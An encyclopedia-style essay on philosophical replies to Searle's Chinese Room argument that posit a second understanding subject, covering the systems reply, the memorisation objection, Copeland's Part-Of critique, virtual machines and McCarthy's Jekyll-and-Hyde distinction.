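# Replies to the Chinese Room argument that posit a second subject

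## The Chinese Room, the systems reply and the memorisation objection

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) devised it to show that no computer understands language merely because it runs a program. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries by 27 researchers and his answers to them.

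Many of Searle's critics accept that the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but argue that something else might. The best-known candidate, proposed by the systems reply, is the whole system of person, rules and paper. A less familiar group of replies proposes a second subject, distinct from the person, that understands Chinese and exists because the person is following the rules. To see why anyone would propose this, readers first need Searle's argument and then his answer to the systems reply.

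### Programs and the things that run them

A program is a list of instructions explicit enough that a person or machine can follow them without knowing what the program is for. Implementing a program means carrying out its steps. Electronic computers do this with circuits, but a person with a pencil can do it too. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for playing chess. A person follows instructions in ordinary English and writes down strings such as "N–QB7", without needing to know how to play chess or even that the strings are chess moves. Searle mentions an odder implementation, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's design for a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

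Two views about the mind make this freedom of materials important. Functionalists hold that a state's causal role, not its material, makes it the mental state it is. A doorstop can be wood or rubber as long as it holds a door; in the same way, pain would be whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing and the wish for it to stop. Computationalists go further and say that these roles are steps in a computation, so that having a mind consists in running the right program. *Mind, computational theories of* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the mind on this view as roughly the "software program" of the brain, and calls the view the most influential form of functionalism. If this view is true, anything that implements the right program has a mind, whether or not it is made of neurons, and that ought to include a person working through the program with a pencil.

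### Strong AI and the story programs

Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He contrasts it with weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. He does not object to weak AI.

Searle's first target was a group of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. He chose them because he knew them better than any similar work and thought them a very clear example, though he had only recently learned about them. In 1987 he told Bruce Krajewski, in *Interview with John Searle*, that he had been due to lecture at Yale, knew nothing about the research there, bought a book to read on the way, and thought of the Chinese Room during the flight, "between cocktails and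 dinner".

Lehnert (1975), in *What Makes Sam Run?*, describes one of the Yale programs, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). In one story, John goes to a restaurant, a hostess seats him and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip. The story never says that he eats. When asked what John ate, SAM still printed "Lobster", and when asked whether he enjoyed it, SAM printed "Probably".

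SAM could do this because its programmers had given it a script, a stored outline of a typical restaurant visit in which the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The program matched the story's sentences to events in the script and used the script to fill in the missing events. To answer many "why" questions, it used a stored hierarchy of goals. Going to the restaurant was one level below eating, so when someone asked why John went to the restaurant, SAM moved up a level and printed "So John could eat." A patient clerk could do all of this by hand, because each operation consists of matching and looking things up.

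The Yale group did use the word "understand". Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, called SAM "capable of using scripts to understand". Searle attributes two claims to partisans of Strong AI who look at such a program:

1. The machine literally understands the story and provides the answers.
2. What the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand stories.

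He adds in a note that he is not attributing these claims to Schank. But the second claim was at least close to Schank's ambitions. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalls that he wanted his representations of meaning to be "as psychologically correct as possible", and regrets that psychologists had been slow to treat a computer program as the embodiment of a theory.

Searle's argument does not depend on how SAM works. He says that it applies equally to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's conversation program, to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language program, and to any other computer simulation of human mental life. This generality matters because the question is whether any program could understand, and few people would now defend the view that a table of restaurant events understands restaurants.

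### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. So he imagines himself in the computer's place, alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room give the man a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which symbols in that batch. He understands the rules perfectly well. They identify the Chinese symbols entirely by shape, which is all Searle means by calling the symbols "formal". The man never learns that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call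 the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program".

Suppose the question is why John went to the restaurant, and the rules resemble SAM's. The man in the room (the operator) finds a row of shapes in his papers that matches the row on the slip. Following a rule, he goes to another row and copies it out. He has written, in Chinese, that John wanted to eat, but he does not know that the slip mentioned John or a restaurant, or that it was a question.

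Searle then supposes that the programmers get so good at writing the rules, and the operator so good at following them, that nobody outside the room can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To those outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he answers the English questions because he knows what the words mean, and produces the Chinese answers by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to him. The English questions give the reader a clear case of understanding to compare with the Chinese case in the same man.

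Searle applies this to the two claims. Against the claim that the computer understands, he says that as the operator he has the inputs, the outputs and the program, yet "I still understand nothing." A computer running the program has nothing that the operator lacks, so it understands nothing either. Against the claim that the program explains understanding, he argues that a program that can run without any understanding cannot be enough to explain it. He grants, as an empirical possibility, that the program might be part of the explanation, but says nobody has given the slightest reason to believe that it is.

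The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument against the first claim in three lines:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore Strong AI is false.

A "computing system" in the first line is anything that can run a program, human beings included. The thought experiment supports the second line.

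Searle anticipates the complaint that "understand" is vague. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, since he follows stories better in English than in French, and better in French than in German. But there are clear cases at both ends, and his argument needs only those. He says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, and that the programmed computer's understanding is also "zero", rather than partial or incomplete like his understanding of German.

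Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that think. He allows that other materials might also produce thought if they had the same causal powers as a brain, and he leaves it to science to find out whether any do. But he denies that running a program could ever be sufficient by itself. He says it would lack what philosophers call intentionality, the property of beliefs, desires and similar states that makes them about something. The operator can think about hamburgers in English, but when he handles the Chinese character for hamburger, he is thinking only about a shape.

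### The systems reply

Searle tried the example on people working in artificial intelligence before publishing it, and in his paper he answers the replies he heard most often. The first, which he labels "Berkeley", is the systems reply. Its defenders concede that the operator does not understand the story, but they hold that he is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes a ledger containing the rules, scratch paper and pencils for the calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols.

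The systems reply compares the operator in the room to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions one after another. The processor works at every step, but the script, the story and the program are stored outside it, in memory. Nobody who says that a computer understands a story means that the processor does. So a defender of the systems reply can accept the operator's report that he understands nothing, but deny that this settles whether the whole system understands.

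Searle found it incredible that a man who does not understand Chinese could form, together with some bits of paper, a system that does. He wrote that he was somewhat embarrassed even to answer the idea. Incredulity is a weak argument against people who think that a brain understands although none of its neurons do, but Searle also gave a further argument.

### Learning the rules by heart

Searle answers with the memorisation objection, in which he changes the story one piece at a time until the operator is the only part of the system left.

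First, the operator memorises the ledger of rules and the data banks of Chinese symbols. Then he does all the calculations in his head instead of on scratch paper. He no longer needs the room, so Searle imagines him working outdoors. Someone hands him a question in Chinese, he runs through the rules in memory, and he writes a reply as good as a native speaker's.

The systems reply attributes the understanding to a whole system of which the operator is one part. In Searle's memorisation objection, the operator memorises the rules and data and does all the calculations in his head, so "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him." He has learned a huge number of facts about which shapes follow which, but he still could not pick out the Chinese word for hamburger if he were hungry. Searle concludes that the system does not understand Chinese either, because the operator does not and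 "the system is just a part of him".

No human being could memorise a program able to pass for a native speaker, let alone run it in his head at the pace of a conversation, but Searle needs this to be possible only in principle. Strong AI holds that the way a program is implemented makes no difference, so it would not help Strong AI if understanding depended on the rules being on paper or on the operator having a poor memory.

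The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Searle's memorisation objection resembles a later argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined a man named Otto who has lost his memory and uses a notebook in its place. If a person can extend his abilities by moving information from his head into a notebook, then moving the notebook's contents into his head should give him whatever abilities he and the notebook had together. The operator memorises everything in the room and still doesn't understand Chinese. On Searle's reasoning, then, there was no understanding of Chinese in the room to begin with.

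Searle also uses the memorisation objection against a more ambitious proposal. Suppose the program simulates, synapse by synapse, the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, instead of consulting facts about restaurants. Searle has the operator run this program by opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the suggestion that the two together understand it, he replies that the man could in principle learn the layout of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Making the program more detailed therefore doesn't protect the systems reply from the objection.

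How much the objection establishes depends on its last step, the inference that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself does not. Even if the operator, having memorised everything, sincerely and correctly says in English that he knows no Chinese, could his running the rules in his head bring into existence someone else who understands the Chinese questions? The computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it could in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the memorising man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, and contends that Jekyll may understand Chinese, given certain further conditions, while Hyde does not.

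Searle anticipated this in the same paper. He considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and answers that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

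## What follows from the operator's failure to understand

Philosophers who posit a second subject accept the operator's report that he understands no Chinese, but dispute how much Searle can infer from it. One can examine that inference without deciding whether a second subject exists, since it can fail even if Searle's conclusion is true.

### The missing premise

The philosopher David Cole separates three claims that a reader of Searle's story can easily run together:

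1. The operator would not understand Chinese as a result of following the program.
2. A computer running the program would not understand Chinese.
3. Programming a computer cannot produce an understanding of Chinese.

The story directly supports only the claim that the operator doesn't understand. To extend this claim to the computer, Searle needs the two to be alike in every relevant respect, and he thinks they are because the computer has nothing the operator lacks. Someone who posits a second subject can grant him this. If the man who carries out the steps doesn't understand, perhaps the machine that carries them out doesn't either.

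The claim about programming is wider, because it leaves open who would have the understanding. A woman who knows no Chinese can give birth to a child who grows up speaking it, so someone can produce an understander of Chinese without being one. To rule out that following the program also produces one, Searle needs the further premise that no mind except the operator's is present when he follows the rules. His conclusion then follows, since the only mind present does not understand Chinese. Without that premise, the argument shows only that whoever implements the program need not understand Chinese, which is much weaker than Searle's thesis that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.

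The argument assumes that the man is the only mind in the room. This premise is easy to miss because the story seems to include it, since one man goes in and everything else there is paper. But computationalists hold that running the right program creates a mind, and the fact that only one person went in cannot show that they are wrong.

### Bill and his company

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1993) reduces the original argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that no amount of symbol manipulation by the operator enables the operator to understand the Chinese input. The conclusion is that no amount of it enables the whole system to understand the input. To show that this doesn't follow, Copeland parodies the argument with Bill the cleaner, who has never sold pyjamas to Korea, though the company he works for may have. Ned Block (1995),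 in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, credits Copeland and retells the story with uranium and North Korea.

Robert Damper's *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (2004) reports that Copeland's 2002 chapter, *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View*, turns the man in the room into a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan. This does not show whether the organisation he belongs to has any. Damper objects that company law creates such organisations to act as proxies for individuals, so they are quite unlike the Chinese Room. He is right about the difference, but it doesn't rescue the inference from the man's failure to understand to the room's. Copeland uses the example only to show that a premise about a part does not by itself yield a conclusion about the whole, and any clear case will do for that.

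Block divides the systems reply into a negative claim, that the inference from Bill to his company fails, and a positive claim, that the whole system understands Chinese. Copeland asserts only the negative claim, which he calls the logical reply, and he agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question. Damper thinks this distinction doesn't help Copeland much, because one could read the systems reply as the claim that understanding *could* reside in the whole system. Still, the distinction affects the burden of proof, because someone who says that the room understands Chinese has to give a reason to believe it, while someone who points to a missing premise does not.

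Searle later adapted his story to neural networks, which compute through large numbers of simple connected units. He imagines a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who play the parts of the units and connections. None of them knows Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system as a whole cannot learn what any Chinese word means. In Copeland's more detailed version, the players hand one another green and red plastic tokens, following lists of who gets them and how many. Copeland agrees that no player would learn Chinese this way, but he thinks inferring that the gym wouldn't either is even more obviously a mistake than inferring that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the operator doesn't.

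Cole reversed this kind of story in a 1984 thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of its own work, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Since none of the neurons understands English, they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who did, but they would be wrong. And if each neuron happened to think in Chinese, the person they jointly produced might still know only English.

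### If the man does not understand, does any part of him?

Searle's memorisation objection is supposed to close the gap between the operator and the system. Once the operator has learned everything by heart, the system is inside him, so the inference now runs from the whole man to one of his parts. Copeland finds two premises in Searle's answer:

- The system is part of the operator.
- If a person cannot do something, no part of him can do it.

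Copeland calls the second of these premises the Part-Of principle. The argument is valid with both premises, but Searle gives no reason to believe the principle, and Copeland thinks it is false.

In his counterexample, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging any of his faculties. They connect the program to a keyboard and a screen. It proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past, present and future. The man sees the formulas appear on the screen but doesn't understand them. A part of him can prove theorems that he cannot.

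Searle could reply that the kidnapped man can now prove theorems of tense logic, since part of his brain does so. But the man sincerely denies that he can, and Searle would have to overrule him. Searle's critics could then overrule the operator's denial that he understands Chinese. Searle's case depends on treating the operator's denial as conclusive, so he cannot defend the Part-Of principle this way without undermining that case.

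The 2002 chapter uses a more familiar example, catching a cricket ball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland holds that a fielder can do this because parts of his brain solve tensor equations, and that something in Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese while Searle himself did not. A typical fielder could not solve these equations himself, since few cricketers have studied the mathematics.

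The kidnappers also appear in a book Copeland published in 1993, where they make their victim's brain solve tensor equations. Damper calls the scenario "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". But a principle that covers every person and every ability has to hold in imaginary cases too, and a man who has memorised a program for conversing in Chinese is hardly less fanciful. Damper himself counts the Chinese Room among philosophy's wildly implausible scenarios.

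A better defense of Searle limits the principle to understanding. Perhaps a part of someone can solve equations or prove theorems that he cannot, but no part of him can *understand* something that he does not. On this view, the module in the fielder's brain only computes and understands no mathematics. That may well be true. But if the reason is that computing never amounts to understanding, the defender has assumed what the Chinese Room was supposed to show.

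The narrower principle also conflicts with Searle's own views. Copeland imagines researchers making a man's liver emulate a brain, with its own connections to the outside world. Searle does not insist on neurons, so if the liver acquired all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain while the man learned no Chinese, he would have to accept that a part of the man understood Chinese although the man did not. Copeland also quotes Searle as finding nothing odd in the statement that his brain understands English, so he does not object to speaking of parts in this way. The reason for denying that the memorised system understands therefore cannot simply be that it is inside a man who doesn't.

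Block makes a related criticism. He says that Searle argues that the Chinese system has no thoughts in Chinese because the operator isn't aware of any. Block calls this argument invalid because in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others. These cases show that "I am not aware of any such thoughts" doesn't imply "there are no such thoughts in this body". They are no evidence that following a program could create a mind, because a person with multiple personalities has an ordinary human brain.

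Searle's answer to the suggestion of two subsystems does not need the Part-Of principle. In a passage that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* sets beside Block's criticism, he says that the subsystems "are no better off than the man was" and that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, a part that manipulates symbols according to English rules. This accurately describes what the operator does, but it leaves out any further subject for whom the symbols might have meaning. The two sides disagree about whether such a subject exists.

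Even if the Part-Of principle is true, it does not exclude every candidate for a second subject, because it applies only to parts of the man. Some defenders of a second subject deny that it is a part of him or of anything else in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the virtual mind reply as positing an entity distinct from the operator, the other subsystems and the system as a whole. Searle would need a separate argument to exclude that entity.

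### A proof or a judgement of plausibility?

Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, and Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, argued about this gap in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992), an electronic discussion with Block and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes. Perlis took Searle to be offering a proof that computationalism is false, and objected that Searle had no argument to exclude a second mind. Harnad replied that a thought experiment that appeals to intuitions "certainly can't be a proof", and set out what he took to be its real structure:

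1. Suppose that a mental state such as understanding Chinese arises from every implementation of the right program.
2. Suppose that Searle himself implements that program.
3. Searle would not understand Chinese, and neither would anyone or anything else in him.
4. Therefore we should reject computationalism.

Harnad's version states the hidden premise openly by denying that anyone or anything else understands Chinese. He admits that the denials in that step are "intuitive judgments about plausibility" and that other outcomes remain logically possible. Memorising the rules might give Searle himself a conscious understanding of Chinese, create a second conscious mind in him to which he had no access, or produce an unconscious understanding that belonged to nobody. But Harnad says that no one can prove a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and that we are still right to conclude it doesn't.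 He thinks the implausible conclusions of an apparently plausible thesis are good evidence against it.

This did not satisfy Perlis. Computationalists already believe that a mind arises from lower-level processes that are not themselves mental, so he thought that Searle, in calling this conclusion implausible, was only stating his disbelief in computationalism. Perlis added that the man contributes nothing to the argument, which would go through "exactly as badly" with a computer in his place. He did not claim that computationalism is true. He knew of nobody who had proved it and granted that it is implausible from many perspectives, but argued that "it may be implausible and still true."

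Harnad treats the man's own report as evidence. Nobody can get inside a computer to find out whether it understands, but Searle can implement the same program himself and honestly report that he understands nothing. Perlis replies that, if computationalists are right, Searle has put himself at a level where he would not notice the mind he was producing.

Perlis has the better argument about the value of the operator's testimony. Evidence counts against a theory only if the theory makes that evidence less likely than its rivals do. The operator's report that he doesn't understand Chinese is therefore strong evidence against the view that he himself will come to understand it. But those who expect a separate subject to understand predict the same report from him as those who expect nobody to, so it cannot help us choose between these two views.

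That leaves Harnad's judgement that a second mind is too implausible to take seriously. He points out that it would have to come into being purely because someone had memorised a set of symbols and rules, which is nothing like the usual causes of multiple personality. Because the Chinese Room makes this vivid, it might reasonably weaken a reader's confidence in computationalism if they had accepted it without thinking about such cases. But the operator's report tells nothing new to someone who had already considered them and believed in computationalism anyway.

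If Searle's argument is a proof, it covers every program anyone will ever write, however capable. But he then has to establish that no other mind is present, and he hasn't. On Harnad's reading he doesn't have to, because people can reasonably disbelieve a theory without excluding every way it might be true. The argument's strength then depends on what each reader already finds believable, though, and new evidence about minds or programs could outweigh it.

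Searle himself claims more than plausibility for the argument. Damper quotes him as saying, in 2002, that it rests on "two absolutely fundamental logical truths", that syntax (the formal arrangement and handling of symbols) is not semantics (what the symbols mean) and that simulation is not duplication. In the same volume, Harnad wrote that speculation about other systems inside Searle shows only that the argument is not a proof. Damper suspects that Searle's critics would heartily agree.

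### Modal versions of the argument

Some philosophers have looked for the weak step with modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In 2006 Damper fitted the Chinese Room to a general scheme for thought experiments devised by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, explain how the scheme applies. In ordinary language, its five statements are roughly these:

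- Strong AI is true.
- If strong AI is true, a certain claim about implementing the Chinese program is necessarily true.
- If that claim were true and Searle carried out the program by hand, answering like a native speaker, he would understand Chinese.
- It is not possible that he would understand Chinese.
- It is possible for him to carry out the program by hand and answer like a native speaker.

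The five statements are supposed to be inconsistent, so we have to reject at least one. Searle rejects strong AI. A believer in a second subject can keep strong AI and deny that *Searle* would be the one to understand Chinese.

Mulder and Muller show that the scheme also has a technical flaw. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" counts as true by default when no possible situation sufficiently like ours makes A true. In that case the conditional doesn't imply that B is possible, and all five statements can be true together. The contradiction needs the additional premise that if A is possible, and B would be true if A were, then B is possible. They find this premise plausible and cannot imagine anyone basing a position on denying it, so their repair gives Searle's critics little help.

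Shaffer (2009) attacks the argument more directly in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*. He lays it out in nine steps, the first six of which describe the man, his instructions and his success in passing for a Chinese speaker. To reach the conclusion from these, Searle needs the premise that if the man lacks the mental states of a native speaker, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. This restates the hidden premise, since it assumes that if the man lacks the understanding, the symbol manipulation has not produced it.

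Shaffer thinks the usual systems replies beg the question, because their defenders simply assert that the man or the room understands. He instead describes a possible world like ours except that its laws of nature make meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. Syntax can be sufficient for meaning in that world, so the premise Searle needs would be false there, even if a man followed his instructions and knew no Chinese. Shaffer sees no contradiction in such a world and adds that it may be the actual one.

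Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answers that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle does not make the mistake Shaffer attributes to him. If Searle means that syntax never gives rise to meaning in any possible world, then one world where it does would refute him. If he means only that syntax does not guarantee meaning, Shaffer's world doesn't refute him, because he needs just one possible world in which the right program runs and nobody understands. But the Chinese Room supplies a world in which the operator doesn't understand. To conclude that nobody in that world understands, Searle must again assume that no other mind is present.

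### Creating understanding

The operator's failure refutes the claim that whatever runs the right program comes to understand Chinese, but defenders of a second subject can restate what strong AI claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the virtual mind reply holds that the question should be whether "the running computer creates understanding of Chinese". That understanding need not belong to the computer or the operator.

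This departs from the position Searle attacked, since he defined strong AI as the claim that the computer itself understands. But people in AI had not been careful about what was supposed to understand. According to the encyclopedia, the title of a 1978 paper by Schank attributed understanding to his group's computer, while the paper itself attributed it to the program SAM.

The operator's ignorance no longer counts against the restated claim, which makes the claim harder to refute and harder to test. But the gap in Searle's argument is not evidence that the claim is true. Similarly, we cannot infer from Bill's own record that his company has never sold uranium to North Korea, but it may still be true that it never has. Copeland rejects the Chinese Room argument as unsound, but he thinks its conclusion is true of the program SAM.

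## How one mind could run on another

Those who think that a second subject understands Chinese have to explain how the operator could create that subject by following rules. They usually start from computing, where one machine often exists only because another is running a program. They suggest that a mind could depend on the operator in the same way.

### Virtual machines

David Cole, who calls the second subject a virtual person, uses the example of two microprocessors, the Intel 8088 and the Z80. They have different instruction sets (the elementary commands a processor responds to), so a program written for one will not run directly on the other. *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport 1990) quotes Cole as saying that suitable software can make a computer with an 8088 "behave as though it were a Z80". The software takes the Z80 commands one at a time, and for each one the 8088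 carries out a series of its own commands that gives the same result. The computer can then run programs written for the Z80 without containing a Z80 chip.

A virtual machine exists because another machine is running a program that imitates it. For example, an 8088 processor can run software that emulates a Z80, while the virtual Z80 runs a chess game. The virtual Z80 is slower than the 8088, since each of its steps takes many steps of the 8088. If a fault in the chess game puts the Z80 in an endless loop, the 8088 is still working properly, because it is correctly imitating a machine that is stuck. These differences are a reason to count two machines rather than one, even though the virtual Z80 would vanish if the 8088 stopped.

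Virtual machines can also run on other virtual machines. Rapaport, a computer scientist commenting on a paper by Cole, borrows his definitions from a textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum. Under these definitions, every programming language defines a machine that could execute programs in that language directly. Engineers can build that machine, or programmers can imitate it on a machine they already have. Rapaport's group had a conversational program called CASSIE, written in a reasoning system called SNePS, which the group had written in the language Lisp. On one of their computers, other software translated the Lisp into the language C, and the C into the commands of an Encore Multimax. CASSIE therefore ran on several layers of machines, of which only the Multimax was physical.

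The same kind of machine can be virtual in one place and hardware in another, as the Z80 was. Rapaport, following Yorick Wilks, even thinks the distinction is a matter of convention, because engineers could in principle build any virtual machine as hardware.

Rapaport does correct Cole on one point. He thinks that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is a process rather than a program. A program is a text and does nothing by itself, whereas a process is a program being executed. Tanenbaum compares the program to a dead animal, or a model of one, and the process to a live animal. Defenders of a second subject can accept this correction, since none of them thinks that the rule book understands Chinese when no one is executing it.

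### Multiplying 3 by 4

The arrangement is easier to follow with a person in place of the chip. Imagine a clerk who can add 1 to a number, and can jump from one line of a sheet to another, sometimes only on condition that two boxes hold the same number. He knows no other arithmetic. He has three boxes, A, B and C, which hold 3, 0 and 0, and the following sheet:

1. If B holds the same number as A, jump to line 8.
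2. Add 1 to C.
3. Add 1 to C.
4. Add 1 to C.
5. Add 1 to C.
6. Add 1 to B.
7. Jump to line 1.
8. Stop.

On his first trip down the sheet, the clerk raises C from 0 to 4 and B from 0 to 1. After the second trip C holds 8 and B holds 2, and after the third C holds 12 and B holds 3. B now matches A, so line 1 sends him to line 8, where he stops. If box A had held 7, he would have stopped with 28 in box C.

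By following the sheet, the clerk implements a machine that multiplies by 4. Different things are true of him and of the multiplier:

| | The clerk | The multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Add 1; jump | Multiply by 4 |
| Work on a 3 | 23 lines, including 15 additions of 1 | One multiplication |
| Work on a 7 | 51 lines, including 35 additions of 1 | One multiplication |
| Length of a step, at two seconds a line | 2 seconds | 46 seconds for a 3, 102 seconds for a 7 |
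| Box B | One of two boxes he adds to | A count of the fours so far |

The clerk and the multiplier don't even have to make the same mistakes. If the printer leaves out one of the lines that add 1 to C and renumbers the rest, the clerk can follow his sheet perfectly while the multiplier gets the wrong answer, 9.

Nobody would say the multiplier has a mind, but the example makes it seem less strange that a clerk who does not know how to multiply could keep a multiplier running. Defenders of a second subject want to say, similarly, that the operator does not understand Chinese but runs a mind that does.

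### Does the clerk multiply?

Perhaps the clerk does multiply 3 by 4 without knowing it. Rapaport takes a similar view of Chinese. He describes a student who follows the instructions for a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer. The instructions find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (for 12 and 18 it is 6), but she doesn't know this, or even what a greatest common divisor is. Rapaport says she is surely computing greatest common divisors all the same. He thinks every level of a stack does whatever the top level does, down to the physical machine. So if a virtual person in the room understands Chinese, the operator also understands it, by carrying out the program. Rapaport still finds it perfectly reasonable for the operator to say that he doesn't understand Chinese, and sees no contradiction in this.

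The student is a convincing example because "compute" describes getting a result by following a procedure, and we credit the result to whoever follows it. It is much less natural to credit someone with understanding for following a procedure. The operator can produce a perfect reply to a joke in Chinese and still have no idea that anyone made a joke. If we say that he understood the joke, we need another word for what he lacks, which is what Searle was asking about.

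Rapaport is aware of the difficulty. He compares the operator to a man who adds two numbers on a pocket calculator while also adding them in his head, and so has two unrelated ways of adding. But Rapaport then wonders whether the calculator does the adding and the man only pushes buttons, and whether it might be better to say merely that "there is an adding process going on". Someone who believes in a second subject can accept this last description and then ask whose understanding the process amounts to.

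Rapaport also identifies the relation between the operator and such a person as implementation. He writes that "implementation is not identity", so implementing a Chinese speaker does not make the operator that speaker. He says this as a criticism of Cole, but the two agree that the virtual persons are distinct from the operator. Cole argues for this distinction using the example of a room that answers in two languages.

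### Sharing a body and running a mind

Two programs can use one computer without either implementing the other. In time-sharing, the computer alternates between them, working on each for a fraction of a second. In parallel running, two processors work on the two programs at the same time. Either way, an engineer can stop one program and leave the other running. Implementation, by contrast, creates a one-way dependence. If an 8088 processor implements a virtual Z80, switching off the 8088 stops the Z80 too, but the Z80 can crash without harming the 8088.

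McCarthy drew this distinction in a single sentence of *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. In Robert Louis Stevenson's novel, he observed, Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde seem to time-share a body. In Searle's story, by contrast, "one interprets a program specifying the other". To interpret a program, in the programmer's sense, is to take its instructions one after another and do what each requires, as the clerk did with his sheet. It does not involve grasping what the program is for. (The alternative is to compile the program, which means translating the whole of it into the machine's own commands beforehand.)

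In Stevenson's story, Jekyll is absent whenever Hyde is present, but McCarthy's Jekyll can speak Chinese only while Hyde is awake and working through the rules. Hyde managed without Jekyll before he learned the rules, whereas McCarthy's Jekyll did not exist until Hyde began to follow them.

McCarthy's distinction also limits how much the comparison with multiple personality helps Searle's critics, because neither of a patient's two personalities carries out the other's thinking step by step. The critics need the idea of a virtual machine to explain how one person could produce another by following instructions.

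McCarthy said that Jekyll understands Chinese only if "certain other conditions for understanding are met". He needed this qualification because the multiplier stands in the same relation to the clerk as Jekyll does to Hyde, and it understands nothing.

### From Minsky to Haugeland

Two other commentaries printed with Searle's paper in 1980 contained much the same idea as McCarthy's. One was by Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He considered a mind split so that one part "merely executes some causal housekeeping for the other" (quoted in Maudlin 1989, *Computation and Consciousness*), and supposed that each part would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

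The remark about time follows from the way virtual machines work. The clerk's steps take 2 seconds and the multiplier's take 46. With a program for conversing in Chinese, the gap would be far greater, and an operator might work for years on a reply that seemed to the second subject to come to mind at once. Minsky did not find the operator's ignorance at all peculiar, because he believed that the parts of an ordinary mind constantly misread one another. He objected that Searle had made the example too clean by imagining a man whose Chinese has no connection to anything else he knows.

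The other commentary was by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex. They objected that Searle treats himself as the final authority on what goes on in his own mind, and so assumes without argument that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing. He could not tell from a detailed account of the electrical and chemical events in a stranger's brain that the stranger had no thoughts. Sloman and Croucher believed that following the rules himself would put him in no better position to tell that no other mind was present.

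Sloman and Croucher also said more than McCarthy about the other conditions. They held that understanding a sentence requires processes that can affect beliefs, motives and decisions, and that the operations in Searle's story affect none of these. If the operator received a message in Chinese that his house was on fire, he would process the symbols correctly and stay where he was. So they agreed with Searle that the story programs of the time understood nothing. They expected a second mind only from a far richer program with its own motives and beliefs, and they thought such a program could be specified in purely computational terms. If its rules also used what the operator saw and heard, the second mind, which they called a "passenger", could learn a good deal about him from his behaviour and other people's remarks, while he might never discover it.

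Nine years later the philosopher Tim Maudlin tried to identify Searle's mistake. Many objections to computationalism, he noted, describe a computer made of something absurd, such as windmills and old beer cans, and rely on the reader's feeling that such stuff could not be conscious. Maudlin gives that feeling no weight. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but equally incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do. Searle's story works differently, because the man in the room is the sort of thing that is conscious. According to Maudlin, Searle therefore "simply presupposes" that any understanding produced by shuffling the cards must belong to the same self as the man's other thoughts.

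Maudlin thinks the error is clearer with sensations. Suppose a theory holds that running a certain program always produces the experience of a toothache. If a man runs the program by hand, nobody expects his tooth to start hurting. According to the theory, a toothache would occur, but outside his consciousness. The activity of his neurons produces his own experiences, while the computational structure of what he does with the cards would produce the ache. Maudlin sees no reason why experiences with such different origins must combine into one self.

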